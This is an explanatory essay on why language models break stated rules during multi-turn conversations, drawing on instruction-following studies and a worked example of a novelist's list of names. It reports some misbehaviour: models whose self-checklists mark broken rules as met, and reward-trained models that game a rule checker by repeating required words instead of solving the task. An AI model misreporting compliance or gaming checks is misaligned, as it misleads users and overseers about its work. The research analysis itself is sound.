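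However, the minimal sets can't explain much of the gain. Inconsistent lists accounted for fewer than 1 in 100 of the problems that triggered a retry, and the model that gained 15 points had only two such cases. Nearly all the benefit must have come from the retries, which the other methods didn't have. Few contradictions remained, but they were rare from the start because Kawada built every puzzle to be solvable.

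Qwen3-8B's accuracy after a retry was 65.5 per cent when the first answer had left someone out, but only 4.0 per cent when it had broken a listed rule. The feedback on broken rules didn't identify which rule was broken, and Kawada proposes adding that. A checker for the novelist should therefore report "Sage and Skyler both start with S", not just "the list breaks a rule".

Minimal sets are more valuable when the rules conflict. For example, once the novelist has rejected place names and then Blake, no valid list is left. Five demands together cause this: names from nancy.cc's list, at most two syllables, eight different initials, no place names and no Blake. Dropping any one of them makes a valid list possible again. Lifting the ban on Riley would not, because Riley isn't on the neutral list. A program can show the novelist those five demands and ask which one to relax, whereas another correction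 would only change which rule the model breaks.

### Restricting the output during generation

The strictest method prevents the model from writing a forbidden name at all. Before each token, software sets the probability of every token that would break a rule to zero and rescales the rest:

P′(token) = P(token) / (total probability of the allowed tokens).

For the naming task, the software would allow only the 12 checked names. Once the model had written Ari, the software would also block every other name beginning with A. The finished list would meet the rules however high a probability the model gave Riley.

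Ordinary chat windows don't let users apply software rules to a model's output as it is written. A developer needs access to the model's token probabilities or a provider's option for restricting the output. The software also needs rules that it can apply to unfinished text, which excludes rules such as "sounds like a real person". In a seating plan, early choices can leave no permitted place for the last guest, so the software has to look ahead or go back and change them.

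The restriction can also produce odd choices. If the model is likely to start a name with "Ro" because it favours Rowan and Robin, but Rory is the only permitted name with that start, Rory gets all their probability. There is little reason to restrict the model this way for a short list, because software that has a table of acceptable names can choose eight by itself.

### When a correction is the better choice

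Many conversations recover after a user objects. *I Scold My AI. I Would Fail A Student For That* (Illingworth, 2026) describes an August 2026 analysis in which Yijia Shao and four colleagues at Stanford University studied 249,834 conversations with Claude. They found friction, meaning that something in the collaboration went wrong, in 49.7 per cent of them. Users actively tried to fix it 78.7 per cent of the time. Challenging the model's reasoning was productive in 81.5 per cent of cases, asking for something simpler in 80.3 per cent, and correcting a specific factual error in 76.8 per cent.

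Illingworth contrasts these with rephrasing the request, which failed 19.8 per cent of the time. But if every attempt counted as either productive or failed, rephrasing was productive 80.2 per cent of the time, about as often as challenging the reasoning. Rephrasing would be clearly less productive only if many attempts at it counted as neither. People also choose their response to suit the problem, so even a large difference wouldn't show that one response works better than another.

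Anthropic (2026) explains that Claude classified the conversations and the researchers saw only categories and percentages, which makes misclassifications hard to catch. A conversation labeled "productive" also didn't necessarily end with an answer that met every rule. The study is still useful evidence against giving up at the first mistake. According to Anthropic's summary, friction often leads people to clarify what they want, which applies to a novelist who realizes only after seeing "Denver" that they don't want place names.

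A correction is usually the right choice when the draft is mostly good, the fault is easy to name and nobody has yet tried to fix it. Yen and colleagues' instruction-following tests support this, since models that received a verdict on each requirement did better over five attempts than models that started over each time. Correction also suits long drafts that would take a lot of work to replace, and matters of taste that no program can check.

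The wording should identify the specific error. Illingworth reviewed 366 of his own sessions with Claude Code and found that when something went wrong, he said so but left the model to work out the fix 71.8 per cent of the time. He named a specific error 3.8 per cent of the time.

### When to stop

A rough calculation can show when to change method. Divide the chance that each option works by the time it takes, and choose the option with the higher result. In Wang and colleagues' 20-attempt experiment, the first three corrections fixed about 22, 13 and 9 per cent of the remaining failures. Suppose a correction takes half a minute, while a complete new request takes two minutes and works 40 per cent of the time. (The times and the 40 per cent are invented.)

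| Next step | Chance of success | Chance per minute |
|---|---|---|
| First correction | 22% | 44% |
| Second correction | 13% | 26% |
| New request | 40% | 20% |
| Third correction | 9% | 18% |

On these figures, it is worth sending two corrections but not a third. If the new request took only one minute, it would be worth switching to it after the first correction. Anthropic's limit of two is therefore a sensible default, but the best limit depends on how long the new request takes.

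The novelist should save each list, check it against every rule and send at most two corrections, each naming the fault, the rules for the replacement and the names to keep. It makes sense to stop sooner if a revision leaves the fault unchanged or brings back one already fixed. The next step is to check whether any valid list exists. If none does, the novelist has to relax a rule. Otherwise, starting a new chat with the complete request is quickest, and filtering is most reliable. In the constructed exchange, the novelist should have stopped after the second correction, which produced Hazel.

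## What training results show about how instruction-following generalises

The novelist can get a usable list by starting a new chat or filtering individual names, but neither explains why the name Riley reappeared. The ban was in the context throughout, and the model had followed it for two revisions before breaking it again.

### Four explanations

With *poor control*, the model can't control its output precisely enough to follow the rule. For example, it may lose count while writing even though a 400-word limit is in its context. With a *lost rule*, the model can no longer retrieve the rule from the conversation. With an *idle rule*, it can retrieve and state the rule but doesn't apply it when writing. With *narrow training*, the model learned to follow particular kinds of rule, mostly in single requests, and the skill carries over only partly to other rules and longer conversations.

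| Explanation | Can the model state the rule it broke? | Where failures should concentrate | What should reduce them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor control | Yes | Counting, planning and exact form | Many drafts and a checker |
| Lost rule | No | Long conversations | A reminder |
| Idle rule | Yes | Wherever something else pulls the output the other way | A stronger effect of the rule on the writing |
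| Narrow training | Usually | Rules and situations missing from training | Training on what was missing |

Poor control probably doesn't explain why the name Riley came back, since leaving out a name takes no counting. Narrow training might be the reason a rule sits idle while the model writes, so both explanations can apply to the same broken rule.

### Stating a rule while breaking it

A model that has lost a rule should be unable to restate it. *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (Kruthof, 2026) tested this with DriftBench, a set of 38 research briefs from 24 fields. Each brief has five to eight hard rules, such as a spending limit or a minimum sample size, and a few banned moves.

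The model wrote a research proposal. In the main condition, the user then kept sending requests such as "Make it more novel" and "Add one more component", for six turns in all. After each of the first five turns, Kruthof copied the conversation and asked the model, in the copy, to restate the brief. The restatement never entered the original conversation, so it couldn't act as a reminder.

The models restated the rules almost perfectly, and all 1,423 final restatements within the length limit passed an 80 per cent accuracy mark. The table shows how often a model under pressure restated the rules correctly but wrote a final proposal that, according to a judge model, stretched or broke at least one hard rule.

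| Model | Judge: Claude Opus 4.6 | Judge: GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.9% | 42.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15.8% | 68.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.0% | 80.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 55.4% | 95.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.0% | 98.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 76.3% | 96.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.4% | 96.1% |

The rate is above 50% for four of the seven models with one judge and for six with the other. GPT-5.4 does best with both judges, but the worst model differs between them.

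Most of these faults are small. When Opus was the judge, 91 per cent of the runs counted here lost only one point on a 0-to-4 scale, meaning the proposal stretched a rule without clearly breaking it. Each model failed to satisfy between 3 and 15 per cent of its hard rules.

Some proposals were also faulty before any pressure. Those written in response to a single message averaged 3.77 points with Opus as judge and 3.24 with GPT-5.4. If every faulty proposal lost one point, 23 per cent of these proposals were faulty by Opus's scores and 76 per cent by GPT-5.4's. Both judges scored the same 1,057 single-message and pressured runs, out of 2,116 scored runs in all. Their average scores differed considerably, but both showed a fall of about a third of a point under pressure, so the fall is better evidence than the fault rates.

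Human raters confirmed that violations were more common under pressure. Three volunteers and Kruthof rated proposals without knowing which model or condition had produced them. They found an outright violation in 7.7 per cent of the single-message proposals and 36.6 per cent of the pressured ones, still a minority. On 486 rules that both the raters and a judge model assessed, the raters found 61 stretched or broken and the judge found only 26, so the judge missed some faults.

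In another condition, the models had to go back over the brief after the second and fourth turns, which helped some of them. Qwen3-235B's rate fell from 55 to 36 per cent, while Llama's barely moved, from 93 to 92. If the models had only lost track of the rules, the reminders should have helped all of them.

Zhu and Yuan (2026), in *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, ran a similar test with one lasting rule per conversation and no pressure to change the answer. They tested each of seven models 125 times, after 3 to 12 turns. Six models succeeded in 90 to 100 per cent of tests, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 62 per cent. In 70 of the 79 failures, the model could still state the rule in a copy of the conversation. Gemini accounted for 47 of the failures, but the other models could still state the rule in 27 of their 32. When the researchers reinstated the rule after a failure, the model recovered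 fully in 49 of the 79 cases.

The paper's scores for each kind of rule don't agree with its overall scores. GPT-5.4-mini averages 89 per cent across the five kinds but scores 98.4 per cent overall. The overall scores are safer to rely on because they match the counts of failures.

Both studies are evidence against the idea that the model loses the rule, at least in short conversations. But the brief was still in the context, so a model could restate it by copying. Correct restatement shows only that the model can find the rule when asked. The rule may still have had too little influence while the model was writing the proposal, which is the idle-rule explanation.

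DriftBench also differs from the naming exchange in what the user asks for. A request to add a component conflicts directly with a spending limit, and a model might take it as permission to loosen that limit. With corrections such as "Riley is banned", the novelist asks the model to keep a rule, but the model then breaks rules that nobody asked it to relax.

### Rules that need counting

Some failures do come from poor control. Zhu and Yuan tested six of their models, excluding Gemini, to 50 turns. At that point the models could state every rule about numbers, but they broke 5 out of 24, and all five involved counting something within the answer. A reminder is unlikely to help much with those failures. Poor control probably also explains why 12 of 14 models never managed the A-to-Z story in Xu and colleagues' tests.

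For easier rules, models can often produce an acceptable output, but not reliably. *VerIF* (2025) gave two models up to 64 attempts at each IFEval prompt. The share of prompts with at least one passing answer was over 20 percentage points higher than with a single attempt, which is why generating many drafts and checking them works.

Obeying a ban on a single word takes even less control, because the model only has to write some other word. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, 2,500 questions that each have one natural answer and asked for a one-word reply. One version of each question banned that answer, such as asking for the capital of France without the word "Paris".

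Rana first measured how likely the model was to give the natural answer when there was no ban. Call this probability *P*₀. The chance of breaking the ban then followed the curve

P(violation) = 1 / (1 + e^(2.95 − 2.76*P*₀)).

The model broke the ban more often when its habit was stronger, although the rule was equally short and clear each time. The banned word appeared in 5 per cent of answers when *P*₀ was below 0.2 and in 44 per cent when *P*₀ was 0.8 or more.

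These results also suggest that banning a word can make it slightly more likely if the model was unlikely to use it anyway. The published averages imply that a ban lowered the probability of strongly favoured words by about 56 percentage points, but raised the average probability of unlikely words by something like 0.7 points. This suggests that the novelist is right to ban Riley, which keeps turning up, and would gain nothing by also banning names the model hardly ever uses. Listing names leaves far more alternatives than answering a question about the capital of France, so the ban on Riley should fail much less often than 44 per cent of the time.

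### Signals inside the model

Rana also looked at what happened inside the model when a ban failed. The model paid more attention to the forbidden word than to the words "Do not" in 90 per cent of failures and 93 per cent of successes, so this can't be what makes a ban fail, although it is a common explanation.

The model produces each token through 28 successive stages of calculation, called layers, and the difference appeared in the last 6. Without a ban, strongly favoured words reached a probability of about 0.93, both in cases where the ban later worked and in cases where it failed. With the ban, the probability fell to 0.22 in the successes but only to 0.86 in the failures. When Rana replaced the activity in these late layers with activity from a run without the ban, much of the ban's effect disappeared, while doing the same in early layers changed nothing. The ban therefore had some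 effect in the failures, but not enough to overcome the habit. This is the most direct evidence for an idle rule, though it comes from one small model and one kind of rule.

Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs “Know” Internally When They Follow Instructions?*, found a signal in a model's internal activity that predicted whether its answer would follow the instruction. The signal carried over to new tasks with the same kinds of instruction, but predicted little better than chance for new kinds of instruction. This suggests that models don't have a single internal signal for following all kinds of instruction.

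*Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering* (2024) tested *steering*, which adds a fixed pattern to a model's internal activity to make it more likely to follow a rule. When the request left the rule out, outputs met it about 10 per cent of the time without steering and about 30 per cent with it. Writing the rule in the request worked much better, with outputs meeting it 60 to 90 per cent of the time.

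*Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026) points out that a pattern computed in advance can't adapt to the text as it develops, which is one limit of the method. The rule about first letters is an example, because the letters to avoid change after every name.

Steering results also need a control. *Who is In Charge?* (2025) studied conflicts between a developer's instructions and a user's. Steering made the model more compliant regardless of whose instruction it was, and even random patterns raised compliance when they were strong enough. Higher compliance after steering is therefore weak evidence that the researchers found the signal for a particular rule.

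More recent work shows that a signal can be read from a model's internal activity without controlling its output. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, studied unstated requirements. When asked whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash, many models say to walk, although the car has to be there. A simple classifier could detect whether a question contained such a requirement from the internal activity of two open models, with 94.5 per cent accuracy for Qwen3-14B and 88 per cent for GPT-OSS-20B.

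The researchers then copied in activity from a version of the question that stated the requirement explicitly. This multiplied the odds of the right answer over the tempting one by about 600 (e^6.4) in Qwen3-14B but changed almost nothing in GPT-OSS-20B. A signal that a classifier can read can therefore influence the answer in one model and not in another. The classifier may also have detected differences in wording between the questions, in which case its accuracy wouldn't show that the model had worked out the requirement.

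*Interpretability without actionability* (2026) describes a similar gap in medical cases. A classifier reading Qwen 2.5 7B's internal activity scored 98.2 per cent at separating hazardous from harmless cases, but the model's written answers flagged only 45.1 per cent of the hazards. The paper reports the difference as a 53-point gap, but subtracting the figures isn't quite valid, because the first measures how well the classifier ranks pairs of cases and the second is the share of hazards flagged. The task also isn't rule-following, so it supports the idea that a model can represent a rule without following it only by analogy.

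### Familiar and unfamiliar kinds of rule

None of this explains why a rule has a stronger effect in some cases than in others. Training may explain the difference, and Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) studied it directly in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*.

Developers often measure instruction-following with IFEval, which has 25 kinds of rule, and many also train on similar rules. A newer benchmark, IFBench, tests 58 other kinds, such as writing two statements for every question. TÜLU 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, scored 82.4 per cent on IFEval and 28.9 per cent on IFBench. Leading models of the time, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, also scored below 50 per cent on IFBench.

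The researchers conclude that models overfit to the familiar rules. The performance gap between familiar and new rules doesn't establish this alone, because many of the new rules are harder. Keeping a two-to-one ratio of statements to questions, for example, would be difficult however many examples the model had seen.

Their training experiments are better evidence. They took an earlier version of TÜLU 3 and rewarded it whenever a program confirmed that its output met the rules. The training covered the 25 kinds of rule in IFEval and 29 others, but none of the 58 in IFBench. The model's score rose from 81.1 to 92.2 per cent on IFEval and from 25.5 to 44.6 per cent on IFBench, so the skill partly carried over to kinds of rule it had never trained on.

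Performance also depended on the numbers in a rule, even when nothing else about the rule changed. In one experiment, a model trained on limits of 20 to 40 sentences did worse on limits of 1 to 20 than a model trained on limits of 1 to 20. Training on a wider range that included the test values worked as well as training on the exact range, and often better. Test difficulty can't easily explain these differences, because the tests were identical and only the training examples differed.

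If the narrow-training explanation is right, single-turn training should also carry over poorly to conversations. Pyatkin and colleagues tested a simple case, in which the model has already answered a request and the user asks for a rewrite that follows a rule. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in three ways.

| Training examples | Single request, IFEval rules | Single request, new rules | Rewrite, IFEval rules | Rewrite, new rules |
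|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single requests | 89.1% | 45.9% | 85.2% | 71.7% |
| Rewrites | 81.5% | 34.7% | 90.2% | 68.6% |
| Both | 86.6% | 54.8% | 89.5% | 72.9% |

The model trained only on single requests did well at rewriting. Training on rewrites raised scores by 5 points on the familiar rules and lowered them by 3 on the new ones. These results therefore give little support to this part of the explanation. However, each rewrite had one new rule to meet and no earlier rules to preserve, so a model could do perfectly on this test and still lose Hayden while replacing Riley.

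Rewarding models for following rules taught them to satisfy the rule checker, which is only part of what a user wants. In one published example, a model had to solve a problem about a flower shop's profits and include several required words in the answer. It repeated the words many times and left the problem unsolved. After this kind of training, the TÜLU model's score on AlpacaEval, a test of general answer quality, fell from 33.5 to 21.3. When the researchers added a reward for general quality, that score recovered to 31.6, but the IFBench score dropped to 30.

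How far the skill carries over also depends on the training method. In *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits*, Yakovleva, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-32B to follow rules about its written reasoning, such as reasoning in Chinese and answering in English.

| Training method | Trained kinds of rule | New kinds of rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | 2% |
| Reward for the whole output | 64% | 30% |
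| Small corrections, from a fixed set of outputs | 87% | 68% |
| Small corrections, updated as the model improves | 97% | 34% |

The method with the highest score on trained rules did only half as well on new rules as the method just above it in the table. A developer who tested only trained rules would have picked the wrong method. These rules apply to the model's reasoning, not its final answer, so the percentages don't carry over to a list of names. They do show that near-perfect scores on trained rules are a poor guide to performance on new ones.

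### Rewording the request

Users rarely word their requests the way a benchmark does. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) expanded each of IFEval's 541 prompts into a group of ten related ones. Some rephrase the original, some add an unrelated rule, and some change a detail, such as asking for around 450 words instead of at least 400. A model gets credit for a group only if it passes all ten.

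GPT-5, the best of 46 models, fell from 95.9 per cent on the original prompts to 78.4 per cent on whole groups. The smallest Qwen3 model fell from 58.0 to 22.2 per cent. These drops don't necessarily show great sensitivity to wording, because a model must pass all ten prompts in a group. If GPT-5 passed each prompt 95.9 per cent of the time, independently of the others, it would pass all ten only 66 per cent of the time (0.959¹⁰). It did better than that because its failures clustered in the same groups.

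GPT-5 passed the original and three rephrasings in 90.4 per cent of groups. With three changes of detail the figure was 88.7 per cent, and with three added rules it was 86.5. The researchers scored only the original rules, so an added rule could lower the score only by making the model break one of those. Extra rules lowered this model's pass rate more than rewording did, so the novelist should worry less about how to phrase the ban on Riley than about how many other rules go with it.

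### Reporting the rules and obeying them

In *StateWise*, Varshney and Yadav tested whether a model trained to keep track of its rules also obeys them. The conversations lasted four to eight turns, during which a scripted user added, changed and withdrew formatting rules. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to list the current and withdrawn rules before each answer. They measured relapse as the share of withdrawn rules that the answer still followed, excluding rules that answers often meet by chance.

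| Llama-3.1-8B | Relapse, familiar kinds of rule | Relapse, with new kinds included |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Trained to obey rules in single requests | 14.8% | 16.4% |
| Trained to list the rules and then answer | 25.8% | 24.6% |
| Then trained on contrasts about current rules only | 30.8% | 28.4% |
| Trained instead on contrasts that include relapses | 4.2% | 9.4% |

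After learning to list the rules, the model produced an exactly correct list, including which rules the user had withdrawn, on 92 per cent of turns with familiar kinds of rule. Its relapse rate still more than doubled. Mistakes in the list were too rare to explain much of that increase.

Varshney and Yadav suggest that making a model better at obeying rules also makes it more likely to keep following them after they are withdrawn. The training examples contained only good answers, so they never showed the model that relapsing into a withdrawn rule was a mistake. Varshney and Yadav then paired answers to the same message, one that followed a withdrawn rule and one that didn't, and trained the model to prefer the one that didn't. The training used 931 pairs and took 17 minutes. Relapse on familiar rules fell from 25.8 to 4.2 per cent, while the accuracy of the model's lists fell slightly, from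 92 to 89 per cent.

The improvement depended on the content of the pairs. There was no improvement when the researchers swapped the labels on half of them, and relapse rose further when all the pairs were about current rules. The model needed examples of the specific mistake, as expected if training generalises narrowly.

An outside list of rules worked less well. The two summaries described earlier came from a perfect record of the rules, but the untrained model's relapse rate was still 38 per cent when the summary listed withdrawn rules and 15 per cent when it left them out. With no summary, the rate was 13 per cent, so leaving out the withdrawn rules did not reduce relapses, although the model followed more of the current rules. Asking the untrained model to keep its own list was no better. The list was right on 0.3 per cent of turns, and the model followed fewer of the current rules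 than before.

The contrast training lowered the model's score on IFEval from 72.5 to 66.0 per cent, and on the third request of Multi-IF, where rules only accumulate, from 40.0 to 33.6 per cent. Averaging the trained weights with the original ones recovered most of the IFEval loss and all of the Multi-IF loss, but relapse returned to about its original level.

The researchers repeated the experiment on only one other model, Qwen2.5-7B. Learning to list the rules didn't increase relapse in that model, but the contrast training again reduced it, from 22 to 14 per cent. Both models are small and old. The two stronger models in Zhu's tests never relapsed, so the training could not have reduced their relapse rate. The StateWise result suggests that reporting a rule and obeying it are separate skills in small models, and that training can change one without the other.

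### How the explanations fare

The weakest explanation is that the model has lost the rule. Models break rules in conversations far shorter than their context allows, and they can nearly always restate the rule they have just broken. The explanation may still hold for very long chats in which an application has replaced the early messages with a summary.

Models have poor control over length, counts and overall structure. This may explain why the novelist's first revision repeated the initial S, because choosing eight different initials takes some planning, but it doesn't explain the use of a banned name.

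The explanation that the rule was idle, meaning that it was in the context but didn't control the output, fits the widest range of results. It is also the easiest to satisfy, because it can be applied to any rule in the context that the output breaks. It is informative only when it predicts which rules will fail. Rana's curve does this for banned words by using the strength of the model's habit to predict how often the ban will fail. Explaining the novelist's regressions would require a similar curve for rules that the model had followed in its previous answer, which nobody has yet measured. Jiang and colleagues' finding that models often failed to use clear and accurate feedback is limited in the same way, because it shows where the failure occurs but not why.

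Narrow training has the best experimental support of the explanations, because when researchers changed the training, the pattern of failures changed too. But the explanation is too broad as it stands, since skill at following rules does carry over to new kinds of rule, and skill learned on single requests carries over to simple rewrites. Skill seems to carry over badly to situations that the training never rewarded or penalised, such as having to drop a withdrawn rule. Preserving the rules that a correction doesn't mention could well be another such situation, but none of these studies trained a model on that, so the idea remains a guess. Researchers could easily test it by training a model to prefer revisions that fix the flagged rule and keep the rest over revisions that fix it and break something else.

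### Neither disobedience nor inability

The experiments don't test whether models decide to break the rules they state, although Kruthof's term for this behaviour, "knows-but-violates", could suggest that they understand a rule and choose to break it. Evidence of a decision might be that models broke more rules when they could tell that nobody was checking, or that the violations consistently served some aim. Rana's results give an explanation that doesn't require a motive, in which a strong habit outweighs a weak suppression.

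In DriftBench, models had to end their proposals with a list of the rules and whether each one held. The judge found that 229 of the listed rules had been stretched or broken, but the models marked 223 of these as met and none as broken. They also didn't flag any of the 4,052 rules that they had met, so the lists reported compliance almost regardless of what the proposal contained. This looks more like habit than lying, but it means the lists give users no useful evidence that a proposal follows the rules.

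The failures don't show a general inability to follow rules either. In Zhu and Yuan's tests, DeepSeek V4 Flash kept to its rule all 125 times. When Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-5.4 were put under the same pressure, the same judge found that Llama stretched or broke a rule in 93 per cent of runs and GPT-5.4 in 8 per cent. Even the small Llama model in StateWise stopped following most of the rules its user had withdrawn after only 17 minutes of training on the right examples.
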